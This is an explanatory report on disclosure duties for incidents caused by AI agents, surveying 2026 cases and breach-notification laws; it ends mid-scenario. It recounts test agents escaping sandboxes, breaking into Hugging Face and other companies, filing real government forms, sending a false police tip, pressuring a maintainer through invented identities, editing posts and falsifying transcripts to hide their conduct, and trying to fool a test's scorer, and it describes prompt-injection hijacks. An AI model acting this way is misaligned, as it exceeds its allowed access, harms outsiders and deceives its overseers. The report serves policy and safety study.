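# Disclosure obligations for incidents caused by AI agents

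## What is an AI agent incident, and what does a duty to disclose consist of?

Disclosure obligations for AI agents are legal or voluntary rules about who must be told when an agent causes or nearly causes harm, how soon, and in how much detail. Airlines, drug makers and companies that lose customer data have been subject to similar rules for years. For AI agents, the issue became urgent in 2026. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that after OpenAI discovered that one of its agents had breached Australia's Medicare statistics portal, it waited a month to tell the government, and then wrote to a general public inbox.

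An *AI agent* is an AI model connected to tools so that it can act towards a goal with little human supervision. The tools may include a web browser, a programming environment or a bank account. For example, an agent with a browser and a payment card can book a flight itself, whereas a chatbot returns text about flights and leaves the booking to a person. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) reports that hundreds of thousands of agent tools were in circulation by early 2026. Half of the downloads were of agents meant for unconstrained environments, and most of those agents could browse the web or control a computer.

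Incidents caused by agents are also harder to document. An ordinary AI system performs a task, often in one exchange, so a report of a bad result may need only the input and output. Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Predictable Paths* that an agent pursues a goal over many steps, so an incident spans a sequence of reasoning, tool calls, memory accesses and interactions with outside systems. Because an agent combines tools and data sources as it runs, the conditions that led to an incident may never have existed during testing.

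An agent usually has both a *developer*, which trains the model it runs on, and a *deployer*, which puts it to work. The deployer may be a bank, a hospital or an individual, and a developer that tests its own agents fills both roles. When the roles are separate, each party holds different evidence. The developer knows how it trained the model, while the deployer knows which task it set and which permissions it granted. Neither necessarily sees what happened to the *affected party*, meaning anyone whose systems, data, money or safety the agent's actions touched. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) notes that the downstream effects of agents can be invisible to the companies that monitor the agents. Automated monitoring also has gaps within a company's own services. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of generative AI cloud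 services in which people, rather than monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents.

### Source and target

In an ordinary cyber incident, somebody attacks a computer system or the information on it. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) definition covers any event that endangers the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information without lawful authority, along with violations of law or security policy. When an agent goes beyond its limits, the AI system is the source of the incident rather than its target.

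In October 2026 NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote that distinction into federal guidance, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*. The guidance is voluntary and mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. It uses the US administration's term "super intelligence" where most writers use "AI".

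The agencies define a *control incident* as an event in which one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions and thereby compromise the limits their operator set. These limits may be explicit or implicit, and may define the task or preserve human oversight. An action is "uninstructed" if neither the operator nor any hostile party directed the agent to take it. A *near miss* is an event that did not become a control incident but presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of becoming one.

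This definition does not require harm. An agent that escapes its test environment but affects nothing outside it has still caused a control incident, provided the action was significant. Sidhu and colleagues show that most policy definitions instead start from harm that has already happened, such as a death, a disrupted power grid or damaged property. The word "significant" is a weakness in the agencies' definition, because they leave severity scores to future work.

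The two categories overlap. An agent that breaks into another company's server causes a control incident for its operator and a cybersecurity incident for the server's owner. OpenAI agents caused both when they breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. GovAI, an AI governance think tank, uses that breach as the main example in its policy brief *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. But an agent that makes an unauthorised payment, moves a machine or writes to strangers may not compromise any computer, in which case a law that covers only compromised data or systems will not apply.

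### Uninstructed, misused or hijacked

An agent can do the same damage for different reasons. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes an agent acting *uninstructed*. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, was testing a model on a practice copy of a US government form. The copy failed to load, so the model went to the State Department's live website and submitted the real form instead. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications this way in May and August 2026. The department processed none of them and reported no compromise of its systems.

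*Misuse* is different, because the agent does what its user asks. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), a set of slides for a NIST workshop, gives the example of a state actor that runs offensive cyber operations through several accounts with an AI provider. The victims may know they were attacked but not that an AI system was involved. The provider, which can see the accounts, may be the only party able to tell them.

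A *hijacked* agent follows instructions that an outsider has planted in something it reads, a technique called prompt injection. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) cites a demonstration against Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant. Security testers sent an email containing malicious instructions, and once it had entered the agent's context, they could extract sensitive information without the user's knowledge. Outside the laboratory, *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler has found websites with hidden text meant to steer agents into making cryptocurrency payments. Documented attacks of this sort remain fairly few, which Pustozerova and colleagues attribute to attackers preferring cheaper and more reliable methods, such as ordinary phishing and stolen passwords.

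NIST, NSA and CISA treat a hijacked agent's actions as instructed, so prompt injection does not count as the primary cause of a control incident. This distinction makes sense for engineers, because the repairs differ, but it is a poor guide to who should be told about the event. Someone whose mailbox an agent has emptied needs the same warning whatever the cause, and in the first hours the deployer may not know whether hidden text on a web page was responsible. Unlike a reporting rule based on cause, one based on effect can apply before an investigation has found the cause.

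### The five parts of a disclosure duty

In October 2026 the White House's new task force on AI, the Super Intelligence Force, told developers to disclose incidents with their models immediately and to repair any harm without delay. Hoefer reports that within days the task force had assigned an official to work out how such reports should reach the government. A working duty to disclose has to settle five things, and "immediately" covers only one of them, the deadline.

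The *trigger* is the kind of event that brings the duty into force. Small gaps in its definition matter a great deal. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025), a study of reporting in nine safety-critical industries, cites research on US states that exempted encrypted data from their breach laws. Companies there did not report thefts even when the thief had also taken the encryption key. In states that closed the loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%.

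The *clock* consists of a period and a starting moment, and the starting moment can matter more. In July 2026 an Anthropic model under test sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide. Anthropic detected the tip in late September and notified the department in early October. Suppose a rule had required notice within 72 hours, the period that Fischer and Presta give for the New York and Illinois laws due to take effect in 2027. The notice would have been at least about two months late if the 72 hours started when the model sent the tip, but only days late, or perhaps on time, if they started when Anthropic detected it.

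*Content* is what the notice has to contain, which can range from a few lines to a forensic file. Ezell and colleagues identify three kinds of information that investigators of agent incidents need: activity logs, documentation of the system and access to it, and details of the tools the agent used. Some of this information is sensitive. An agent's chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem before acting, can help explain why a prompt injection succeeded, but public incident databases usually lack it because they depend on voluntary submissions.

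The *recipient* may be an affected party, a government office, other developers, investors or the general public. The federal guidance has separate steps for affected parties, government and the public, whose interests can conflict. For example, when Anthropic published its account of the visa forms, the police tip and similar episodes, it left out the names of the agencies and organisations involved at the request of some of them, according to the news agency report *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (IANS, 2026).

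The last part is *protection for the reporter*, which limits how a report can be used against the person or company that files it. Forms of protection include anonymity and a *safe harbour*, a rule that limits the legal consequences for those who report in good faith. Without such protection, a candid report can expose the reporter to legal risk. A good report sets out which safeguard failed and what the engineers knew at the time, and Hoefer observes that this information would be as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to a safety researcher.

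### Four purposes, and why one notice cannot serve them all

The purpose of incident reporting is still unsettled. Sidhu and colleagues list it among the field's open problems, and Pustozerova and colleagues call the precise goal undefined. Four purposes come up repeatedly: letting victims protect themselves, containing the event, learning from it, and holding someone accountable.

The false homicide tip shows that protection, containment, learning and accountability require very different information. To avoid wasting work, detectives needed a short, quick notice that an AI model had sent the tip and that they should disregard it. Containment meant stopping the model from reaching live forms and finding out whether other police departments had received similar tips. Engineers who want to learn from the incident need to know how a model under test came to submit a tip, which they can find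 out from logs that take time to read. Accountability depends on when Anthropic's staff knew and what they did next.

Each purpose implies its own version of the five parts:

| Purpose | Trigger | Clock | Content | Recipient | Protection for the reporter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-protection | Any effect on outsiders that they can act on | Hours, with the cause still unknown | What the agent touched, and what to check or change | Affected parties | An early warning does not count as an admission of fault |
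| Containment | Activity that continues or could spread | At once, then running updates | Technical traces, accounts, the flaw in use | Whoever can stop it | Confidentiality while the flaw is open |
| Learning | Near misses as well as harm | Weeks, after analysis | The full sequence of actions and the safeguards that failed | Other developers, researchers, a body without power to punish | Strong |
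| Accountability | Harm, or breach of a legal duty | A fixed deadline that a court can check | Who knew what, and when | Regulators, courts, the public | Little for the party at fault |

The sharpest practical conflict is between speed and completeness. OpenAI apologised to Australia for holding back its preliminary findings until it had finished an internal investigation. *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of the most advanced models, warns against reporting deadlines too short for thorough analysis. That is a good reason to allow more time for reports meant to teach other developers, but not to delay notifying a police department. *Staged reporting*, a short early notice followed by fuller reports as facts emerge, removes much of the conflict, and Wei and Heim think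 it may suit severe AI incidents.

Whether to include near misses also depends on the purpose of disclosure. In a hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents did no harm and fewer than 1% did major harm. If AI incidents follow a similar pattern, a duty limited to serious harm would leave out most of the incidents people could learn from, which is why GovAI wants mandatory reporting to include near misses. But a near miss often has no victim to warn, and if the reporting threshold is too low, reports of little value will overwhelm the office that receives them.

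Disclosing in stages cannot settle the dispute over whether to protect those who report. Reporting can serve accountability or learning, and there is evidence that it can work for each. Research cited by Wei and Heim found that mandatory reporting of cyber incidents to state attorneys general cut complaints of identity theft by 10.1% on average, possibly because it deterred careless practice. The Aviation Safety Reporting System, which is meant for learning, has collected more than two million reports since 1975. The US aviation regulator gave the work to NASA, which protects reporters because NASA does not regulate airlines. With certain exceptions, the regulator also cannot use the reports in enforcement. Wei and Heim found few systems that pursue both goals, because people prefer not to file voluntary reports with an agency that can fine them. They suggest that separate goals could require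 separate systems. A developer whose agent has broken into someone else's server would then send several notices about one event, including a quick warning to the server's owner and a frank account for other engineers, which the owner's lawyers would also want to read.

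## What happened in the 2026 incidents, and how did outsiders learn of them?

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face was the first to disclose the break-in publicly, before it knew whose agents they were. In most of the other known cases, the organisation running the agent found the problem in its own records, sometimes months later, and then chose whom to tell.

### The Hugging Face breach

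OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well AI models can find and exploit software flaws. It had switched off some of the models' usual safeguards to measure their full ability, and it kept the agents in a sandbox, an environment meant to have no internet connection. Some of the agents got out on 8 July, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face's live systems. In a technical report published in August, OpenAI said the agents had run code on 41 of the site's data-processing server instances and downloaded four private code repositories. The models involved were GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, which carried out most of the break-in.

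The count of agents comes from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, examined the period from 7 to 13 July at OpenAI's request. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them found an unsanctioned way to communicate, a kind of message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 later joined the attack. These figures are approximate because METR's data missed a small fraction of the activity.

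Hugging Face detected the intrusion within days, using its own AI-assisted monitoring. On 16 July, it told users in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous agent system had reached some internal datasets and several credentials. It advised them to replace their access tokens and check recent account activity. The company had also reported the intrusion to law enforcement and was still working out whether the intruder had reached customer data. It did not know which model had powered the agents, but users could follow the advice without knowing that.

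OpenAI took four more days to connect the attack with its own test. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI's research network, which at first seemed unrelated. The next day, staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on another company's service, and they contacted Hugging Face again. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack. Its investigators had also found an OpenAI server name and the account where the agents had stored the files. The two companies compared records and worked out that they were investigating the same event, and OpenAI announced its role on 21 July.

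In that announcement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally", and credited Hugging Face with stopping it on Hugging Face's side. Press reports soon cast doubt on the first claim. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* carried a Reuters story citing people familiar with the investigation, who said OpenAI had noticed only well after the threat was over. Fox Business' *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week* gives more of the same story. Two people said OpenAI recognised its agent as the source only after reading Hugging Face's post, and Hugging Face had contacted the FBI before OpenAI got in touch about the attack.

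OpenAI's August chronology largely bears this out. The activity its staff discovered internally took place in OpenAI's own network on 19 July, six days after the break-in had ended. The delay also meant that, for five days, police had a report about an unknown attacker that turned out to be a company running a test. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* noted that it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he believed OpenAI had had no malicious intent.

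#### What the first notices left out

The announcement of 21 July did not mention any of the earlier warnings. In late May an internal team at OpenAI saw an agent using an improvised message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June responders traced a monitoring alert to the same kind of behaviour, and the on-call staff let the test continue. On 5 July a second alert led them to discover that agents had taken administrator control of an internal software server. OpenAI shut that server down, told the software's maker about the flaw on 6 July and restarted its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. The agents reached the internet again a day later. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response had not understood how significant the message board was.

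The takeover that OpenAI found on 5 July would probably count as a control incident under the definition that US agencies adopted in October, even though it harmed nobody outside OpenAI. The software's maker heard about the flaw sooner, but other outsiders did not learn of the takeover for a month or more. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) dates the first disclosure of the message board to OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference on 5 August. The full sequence of alerts became public on 26 August, and Axios made it the headline of *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

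In July, the lawyers Arnold and Llerena (2026) listed what the public still needed to know, including how long OpenAI had taken to detect the breach, how quickly it had alerted those affected, and whether it had seen similar incidents before. They wrote in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that state AI laws arguably did not require OpenAI to report the breach. Even if the laws did require a report, a date and a short summary would have nearly satisfied them. OpenAI voluntarily answered the question about earlier incidents five weeks after its first announcement.

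The explanation of the agents' behaviour also changed. In July, OpenAI wrote that the models had broken in to get the test's solutions. In August, METR concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test's automated scorer worked so they could fool it. Such corrections are a normal result of investigation, and this one did not harm Hugging Face, which had to replace the same credentials either way.

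On 28 July OpenAI added that its models had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four services other than Hugging Face during the incident, and a few more accounts during other tests. It said it would continue to notify the owners of the services directly, but it did not name them. The technology chief of one of them, the cloud computing company Modal Labs, told Reuters the same day that an OpenAI agent had hacked a Modal customer, as Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026) reports. The title of Forlini (2026), *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, contrasts Hugging Face's 23-page report with OpenAI's update of that week.

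### Break-ins during an outside laboratory's tests

In May 2026, Google's Gemini model got into protected systems at three real companies during a security exercise. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, had designed the exercise around a fictional company. Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026) summarises Irregular's explanation that the fictional name matched a real internet domain and that some of the test environments had internet access by mistake. Google says that the model mistook the real companies for part of the test and stopped when it realised its error, and that the companies suffered no damage.

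The disclosure of these break-ins began with OpenAI's announcement of 21 July, which prompted Anthropic to search its past cybersecurity tests for cases in which a model had reached the internet from an environment that should have been sealed. Among 141,006 runs in which this could have happened, Anthropic found three incidents, all connected with Irregular's test environment. It published them on 30 July, as its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) confirms. According to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026), a spokesperson for Irregular said that all the relevant developers received notice in late July. Meta disclosed a similar case in August.

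Google made no public statement until 18 September, when *The Wall Street Journal* broke the story. Fischer and Presta write that Google waited nearly two months and spoke only because the newspaper had asked for comment. Their figure is consistent with counting from the late-July notice, but the delay was about four months if counted from the intrusions themselves.

Telling the affected companies may have mattered more than telling the public. Heather Adkins, Google's vice-president of security engineering, said that Google had "ensured the three entities were made aware". If Google did this promptly, the companies could check their systems and change their passwords, and its silence towards everyone else did them little harm. But her statement, as Reuters quoted it, doesn't say when Google notified them, so outsiders cannot judge whether the notice was prompt.

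Anthropic later widened its search. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that the company reviewed 481 million records of its models' work and ended up with four cases, all from tests built by the same outside partner. Anthropic says it notified everyone affected.

### Forms on live government websites

The searches for escapes from sealed environments were badly suited to finding Anthropic's next set of incidents. Its model filed 20 visa forms on the State Department's live website, one in May and 19 in August, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026). The tests that led to these filings were not cybersecurity tests, so the review that Anthropic published on 30 July did not cover them. If anyone had noticed the May form, Anthropic might have fixed the test before the model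 filed the other 19.

Anthropic's reviewers eventually found the visa forms in test transcripts. The company notified US officials in early October and published its account on 9 October. The account also covered the false homicide tip to the Philadelphia police, who called the delay "unacceptable", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). It also described models that had exploited flaws on outside servers and worked around restrictions to reach paid data. Anthropic switched off live internet access for all its internal tests until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably caught such behaviour. These incidents prompted the White House task force to call for immediate disclosure, which was "not optional", according to Cross's *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* (2026).

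The State Department and the Philadelphia police had evidence of these incidents from the start. The department had 20 incomplete applications on its system, and the police had a tip that their email system had flagged as spam, but neither had a practical way to tell that an AI model had written them. An incomplete form looks much the same whether a person or an agent filled it in, and a government website receives plenty of incomplete forms and spam. Hugging Face, by contrast, could see that something had broken into its servers.

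### The UK AI Security Institute's own incident

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, also had an incident in the same month. AISI was the deployer, running Anthropic's and OpenAI's models with their filters against cyber misuse switched off. Unlike OpenAI, it had deliberately given the agents internet access.

On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving a test system. Staff stopped all the runs within about an hour and later reviewed the exercise, which had involved seven models and 122 runs. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in ten of the runs had taken 19 actions outside the limits of the test, directed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol for two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public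 open-source project. It invented several identities and used them to press one of the project's volunteer maintainers to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but wrote that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

AISI told the affected parties before it told the public. It notified GitHub, which hosted the project, and worked with GitHub to remove what the agent had left behind and to notify the users the agent had interacted with. It also contacted other affected parties. AISI published its account on 4 August, a week after the first alert. This was much faster than Google's disclosure or Anthropic's in October, partly because AISI caught the agents within three days of their first stray action.

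The people targeted had grown suspicious on their own. Somebody publicly challenged the code while the agent was still running, and the agent then edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. Such edits may leave affected parties with a misleading record of what happened to them. Because AISI had the full transcripts, it could tell the maintainers that the people pressuring them did not exist.

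### Who noticed first, and which incidents are missing

Fischer and Presta find that no US federal law clearly requires companies to report such breakouts, and that no breakout so far has clearly met the threshold in state AI laws. The last column of this table therefore has few firm entries.

| Incident | First detector | First public source | Legal duty or voluntary |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents enter Hugging Face, July | Victim | Hugging Face, 16 July; OpenAI confirmed its role on 21 July | No clear US duty on OpenAI. It also reported to the EU's AI Office, where the duty is disputed |
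| Claude models enter three organisations' systems during Irregular's tests | Developer, in a retrospective review | Anthropic, 30 July | No clear US duty |
| Gemini enters three companies' systems, May | Apparently a third party, Irregular | *The Wall Street Journal*, 18 September | No clear US duty |
| Agents target an open-source project, July | Deployer, AISI; outsiders had separately challenged the code | AISI, 4 August | Apparently voluntary |
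| Claude files 20 visa applications, May and August | Developer, in a retrospective review | Anthropic, 9 October | No clear US duty |

Hugging Face, a technology company with its own AI-assisted monitoring, is the only victim in the table that both detected the incident and made it public, and even it needed OpenAI's records to learn who was responsible. In every other case, outsiders depended on an organisation that had run or arranged the test to check its logs and disclose what it found. The Medicare breach followed the same pattern. A reporting system that relies on complaints from victims would miss most incidents of this kind. But a reporting deadline that runs from when a developer learns of an incident does little if the developer has no reason to look for one.

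The disclosure dates don't reliably show when the agents misbehaved. All five cases became public between July and October, but the Gemini break-ins, the first visa form and the first messages that OpenAI's agents left for one another all date from May. The disclosures came close together because of a wave of searches for past incidents, which OpenAI's announcement did much to prompt. AISI is now auditing its past tests as well, so more old incidents may surface.

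The known cases are also a biased sample. All five in the table come from tests of advanced models, run by or for organisations that keep detailed transcripts and have staff to read them. AISI says there is no clear indication of similar activity outside testing, but that is only weak reassurance, because an ordinary deployer, such as a small business whose agent sent the wrong files to a stranger, may never check. The cases also don't give a general rate, because the test conditions differed. AISI found unsanctioned actions in ten of 122 runs, while Anthropic found three incidents in 141,006. AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access and a very hard task, whereas most of the runs Anthropic searched presumably stayed in their sandboxes.

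Retrospective reviews can also miss incidents that reviewers don't search for, as the visa forms showed, and they rely on accurate transcripts. METR found that agents in the Hugging Face incident had falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. Companies also decide which findings to publish. Anthropic has said it is setting up a regular process with clear criteria for what it reports and when. Without published criteria, an outsider cannot tell whether a company that reports no incidents has had none, has not looked for any, or has found some and not disclosed them. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that, until 18 September, Google was one of the few AI laboratories that had not disclosed a security lapse.

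## What do data-breach and cyber-incident laws require when the intruder is an AI agent?

Breach laws generally apply regardless of who or what the intruder is. If an AI agent opens a hospital's patient records without permission, the hospital has the same duties as if a criminal had broken in. The company running the agent usually has no duty under these laws, because legislators wrote them for organisations that hold other people's data or run services that others depend on. The duty to report therefore falls on the victim, which may not know about the incident, as in most of the 2026 cases.

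### Laws about personal data

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), known as the GDPR, puts the main duty on the *controller*, the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. A breach can be accidental or unlawful, and can involve loss, alteration, unauthorised access or theft. A small business whose agent emails customer files to a stranger has therefore had a breach, even though nobody attacked it.

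The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's privacy regulators, interprets this definition in its *Guidelines 9/2022 on personal data breach notification under GDPR* (2023). A security incident that doesn't affect personal data is not a GDPR breach. But if an intruder accesses personal data, that is a breach even if the intruder copies nothing.

The controller has to notify its national regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach, where feasible, unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. The EDPB considers a controller aware once it is reasonably certain that an incident has compromised personal data. Before that point, the controller may investigate briefly without starting the 72-hour period. It cannot gain time by ignoring an alert, because a regulator may treat that as a failure to notify.

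In one of the EDPB's examples, an outsider tells a controller that they have accidentally received a customer's personal data, and provides evidence. The EDPB considers the controller to be aware from then on, without doubt. A developer that sent an affected company the logs of its agent's intrusion could start that company's 72-hour notification deadline in the same way. Until then, a company that had noticed nothing would probably not have a deadline, although a regulator could still ask why its security measures had failed to detect the intruder.

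The notice must describe the breach, its likely consequences and the controller's response, give a contact, and estimate how many people and records are affected. The controller can send this information in phases. If the breach is likely to create a high risk for individuals, Article 34 also requires the controller to tell them, in plain language and without undue delay. Exceptions apply, for example when encryption has made the data unreadable to the intruder. A controller that fails to notify can be fined up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide annual turnover.

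The United States has no comprehensive federal data-breach law. All 50 states have their own, as Merken and Scarcella (2026) explain in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, and the details vary. California's law applies when an unauthorised person has *acquired* certain unencrypted personal information, or when the organisation reasonably believes this has happened. New York's law also covers unauthorised *access*. Both states list the kinds of data that count, such as a name combined with a social security number, so stolen source code does not trigger either law.

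The distinction between access and acquisition is hard to apply to an AI agent. A person can look at a customer list without copying it, but text that an agent reads enters its context, and its operator usually keeps a transcript. An agent that has only read a record may therefore have copied it to another company's servers. Before a developer says its agent took no personal data, it needs to check the transcripts as well as the agent's downloads.

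The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) sets a federal breach-notification rule for healthcare providers, health insurers and the companies that handle patient data for them. They have up to 60 days to notify patients, counted from the day they discovered the breach or would have discovered it with reasonable diligence, so they can't extend the deadline by not looking. HIPAA also presumes that unauthorised access is a breach unless the organisation can show a low probability that the intruder compromised the data. Two of the factors are who the intruder was and whether they actually viewed or acquired the information. When the intruder is an AI agent, the best evidence on both is likely to be in the developer's transcripts, which the breached organisation doesn't have.

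Australia's Notifiable Data Breaches scheme has a higher threshold than the GDPR, since it covers only breaches likely to cause someone serious harm. An organisation that suspects such a breach has 30 days to assess it. Once it has reasonable grounds to believe that the breach occurred, it must notify the privacy regulator, the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), and the people at risk as soon as practicable. For the Medicare statistics portal, any duty would have fallen on the Australian body responsible for it, and only if OpenAI's agent had reached personal information whose exposure was likely to cause serious harm.

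In its report on the first half of 2024, the OAIC advises organisations not to rely on assumptions about an intruder's motives, and to lean towards notifying. This caution also makes sense when the intruder is an AI agent, since the people affected need the same warning whatever the agent was trying to do.

### Laws about services and products

Four other laws apply to disrupted services or insecure products, so they can apply even when no personal data is involved. The broadest in Europe is the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2022/2555 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), known as NIS2. It covers mainly medium-sized and large organisations in sectors such as energy, transport, health and digital infrastructure, and requires them to report incidents that significantly affect the services they provide.

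Under the NIS2 text in Hannes Snellman's *Cybersecurity risk-management measures and reporting obligations*, a law firm's online edition of the EU rules, an incident is significant if it is *capable* of causing severe disruption or financial loss, or considerable damage to others, so some near misses count. NIS2 also requires reporting in stages, which ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, summarises as 24 hours, 72 hours and one month. The first warning can be very short. In it, the organisation states, where applicable, whether it suspects an unlawful or malicious act and whether the incident could affect other countries. The second notice gives an initial assessment of severity, and the final report covers the likely root cause.

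Banks, insurers and other financial firms in the EU follow the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) instead. Its shortest reporting deadline is four hours after the firm classifies an incident as major. To stop firms from delaying the classification, the rules also set a limit of 24 hours after the firm becomes aware of the incident.

The Cyber Resilience Act comes closest to binding AI developers, because it applies to manufacturers of hardware and software products. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report any vulnerability in their products that attackers are actively exploiting and any severe incident that affects a product's security. *EU CRA Article 14 Hits Sep 11* (Callahan, 2026) argues that the Act clearly covers AI agents but concedes that it may not cover services available only through a website. The Act plausibly covers an agent that customers install on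 their own computers. If attackers hijacked such an agent through a flaw in its software, the manufacturer could have to send a first warning within 24 hours.

An agent can break into somebody else's server without any attacker exploiting a flaw in the agent. The reportable vulnerability, if there is one, is then in the server's software, and the maker of that software must report it. But the Act's definition requires reliable evidence that a malicious actor exploited the flaw, and its preamble excludes flaws found in good-faith testing. A test agent's break-in to a stranger's server is not clearly malicious exploitation or good-faith testing.

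In the United States, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) became law in 2022, but its reporting duties have not started. They depend on a rule from CISA, which missed an October 2025 deadline to finish it. *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the final rule went to the White House for review on 1 October 2026 and was still pending on 10 November. Until the rule takes effect, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA.

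CISA's 2024 proposal would have covered an estimated 316,000 organisations, and many commenters asked for a narrower scope. The law firm Wiley notes in *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* that the final text is not public, so it is unknown how far CISA has met these requests. It is more certain that organisations will have 72 hours to report an incident after they reasonably believe a reportable one has occurred, and 24 hours to report a ransom payment after making it.

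| Law | Who reports | Trigger | Clock starts at | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 33 | Controller | Personal data breach, unless a risk to people is unlikely | Awareness | 72 hours, where feasible | Data protection regulator |
| GDPR, Article 34 | Controller | Breach likely to create a high risk to people | Awareness | Without undue delay | Affected individuals |
| US state laws | Organisation that owns or licenses the data | Acquisition of listed personal data; in some states, access | Usually discovery | 30 days in California and New York; many states set no fixed number | Individuals, often also the state attorney general |
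| HIPAA | Healthcare providers and insurers | Breach of unsecured health data | Discovery, or when reasonable diligence would have led to it | At most 60 days; yearly to the health department for breaches affecting fewer than 500 people | Individuals, the health department, and local media for large breaches |
| Australia's scheme | Organisations under the Privacy Act | Breach likely to cause serious harm | Suspicion, then reasonable belief | 30 days to assess, then as soon as practicable | OAIC and individuals at risk |
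| NIS2 | Essential and important entities | Significant incident | Awareness | 24 hours, 72 hours, then a final report one month after the second notice | National response team or authority; service users where appropriate |
| DORA | Financial firms | Major technology incident | Classification as major | 4 hours, and no later than 24 hours after awareness; two further reports | Financial supervisor; clients whose financial interests suffer |
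| Cyber Resilience Act | Manufacturers | Actively exploited vulnerability, or severe incident | Awareness | 24 hours, 72 hours, then a final report 14 days after a fix is available, or one month after the second notice for an incident | National response team and ENISA; affected users |
| CIRCIA (not yet in force) | Critical infrastructure organisations | Substantial cyber incident, or ransom payment | Reasonable belief, or payment | 72 hours, or 24 hours for a ransom | CISA |

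A single intrusion can trigger several of these deadlines. A European bank that loses customer data may have to report under both DORA and the GDPR, on different forms and to different authorities. Taylor Wessing's *The Digital Omnibus and incident reporting* names six EU regimes that overlap in this way. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a single entry point run by ENISA, where an organisation would file once and the system would pass the report to each authority.

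That plan has since lost the support of national governments. France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden set out their objections in March 2026 in the Council of the EU's *Non-Paper on Single Entry point for incident notifications* (2026). Several governments considered the system too complex and a possible risk to national security, according to Agence Europe's *Trade secrets, rules on cookies and reporting of cyber incidents*. On 21 October the Council, which represents the member states, agreed on a negotiating position with a separate entry point in each country and only an information point at EU level. Negotiations cannot begin until the European Parliament settles its own position, as The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026) reports.

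The same package could weaken the GDPR duty. The Commission wants controllers to notify regulators only of high-risk breaches, and wants to give controllers 96 hours to do so instead of 72. The Council also favours longer deadlines, but Diario Sabemos' *Bruselas quiere simplificar el RGPD* (2026) stressed in early November that no existing obligation had changed. A single portal would save victims some paperwork, but it would not help a victim that doesn't know about the intrusion or oblige the developer to file anything.

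### An agent enters a server and copies no personal data

Suppose a developer is testing an agent, and it escapes its sandbox, exploits a software flaw and enters another company's server. The agent reads source code and configuration files but changes nothing and copies no personal data. The developer discovers this in the transcripts six weeks later.

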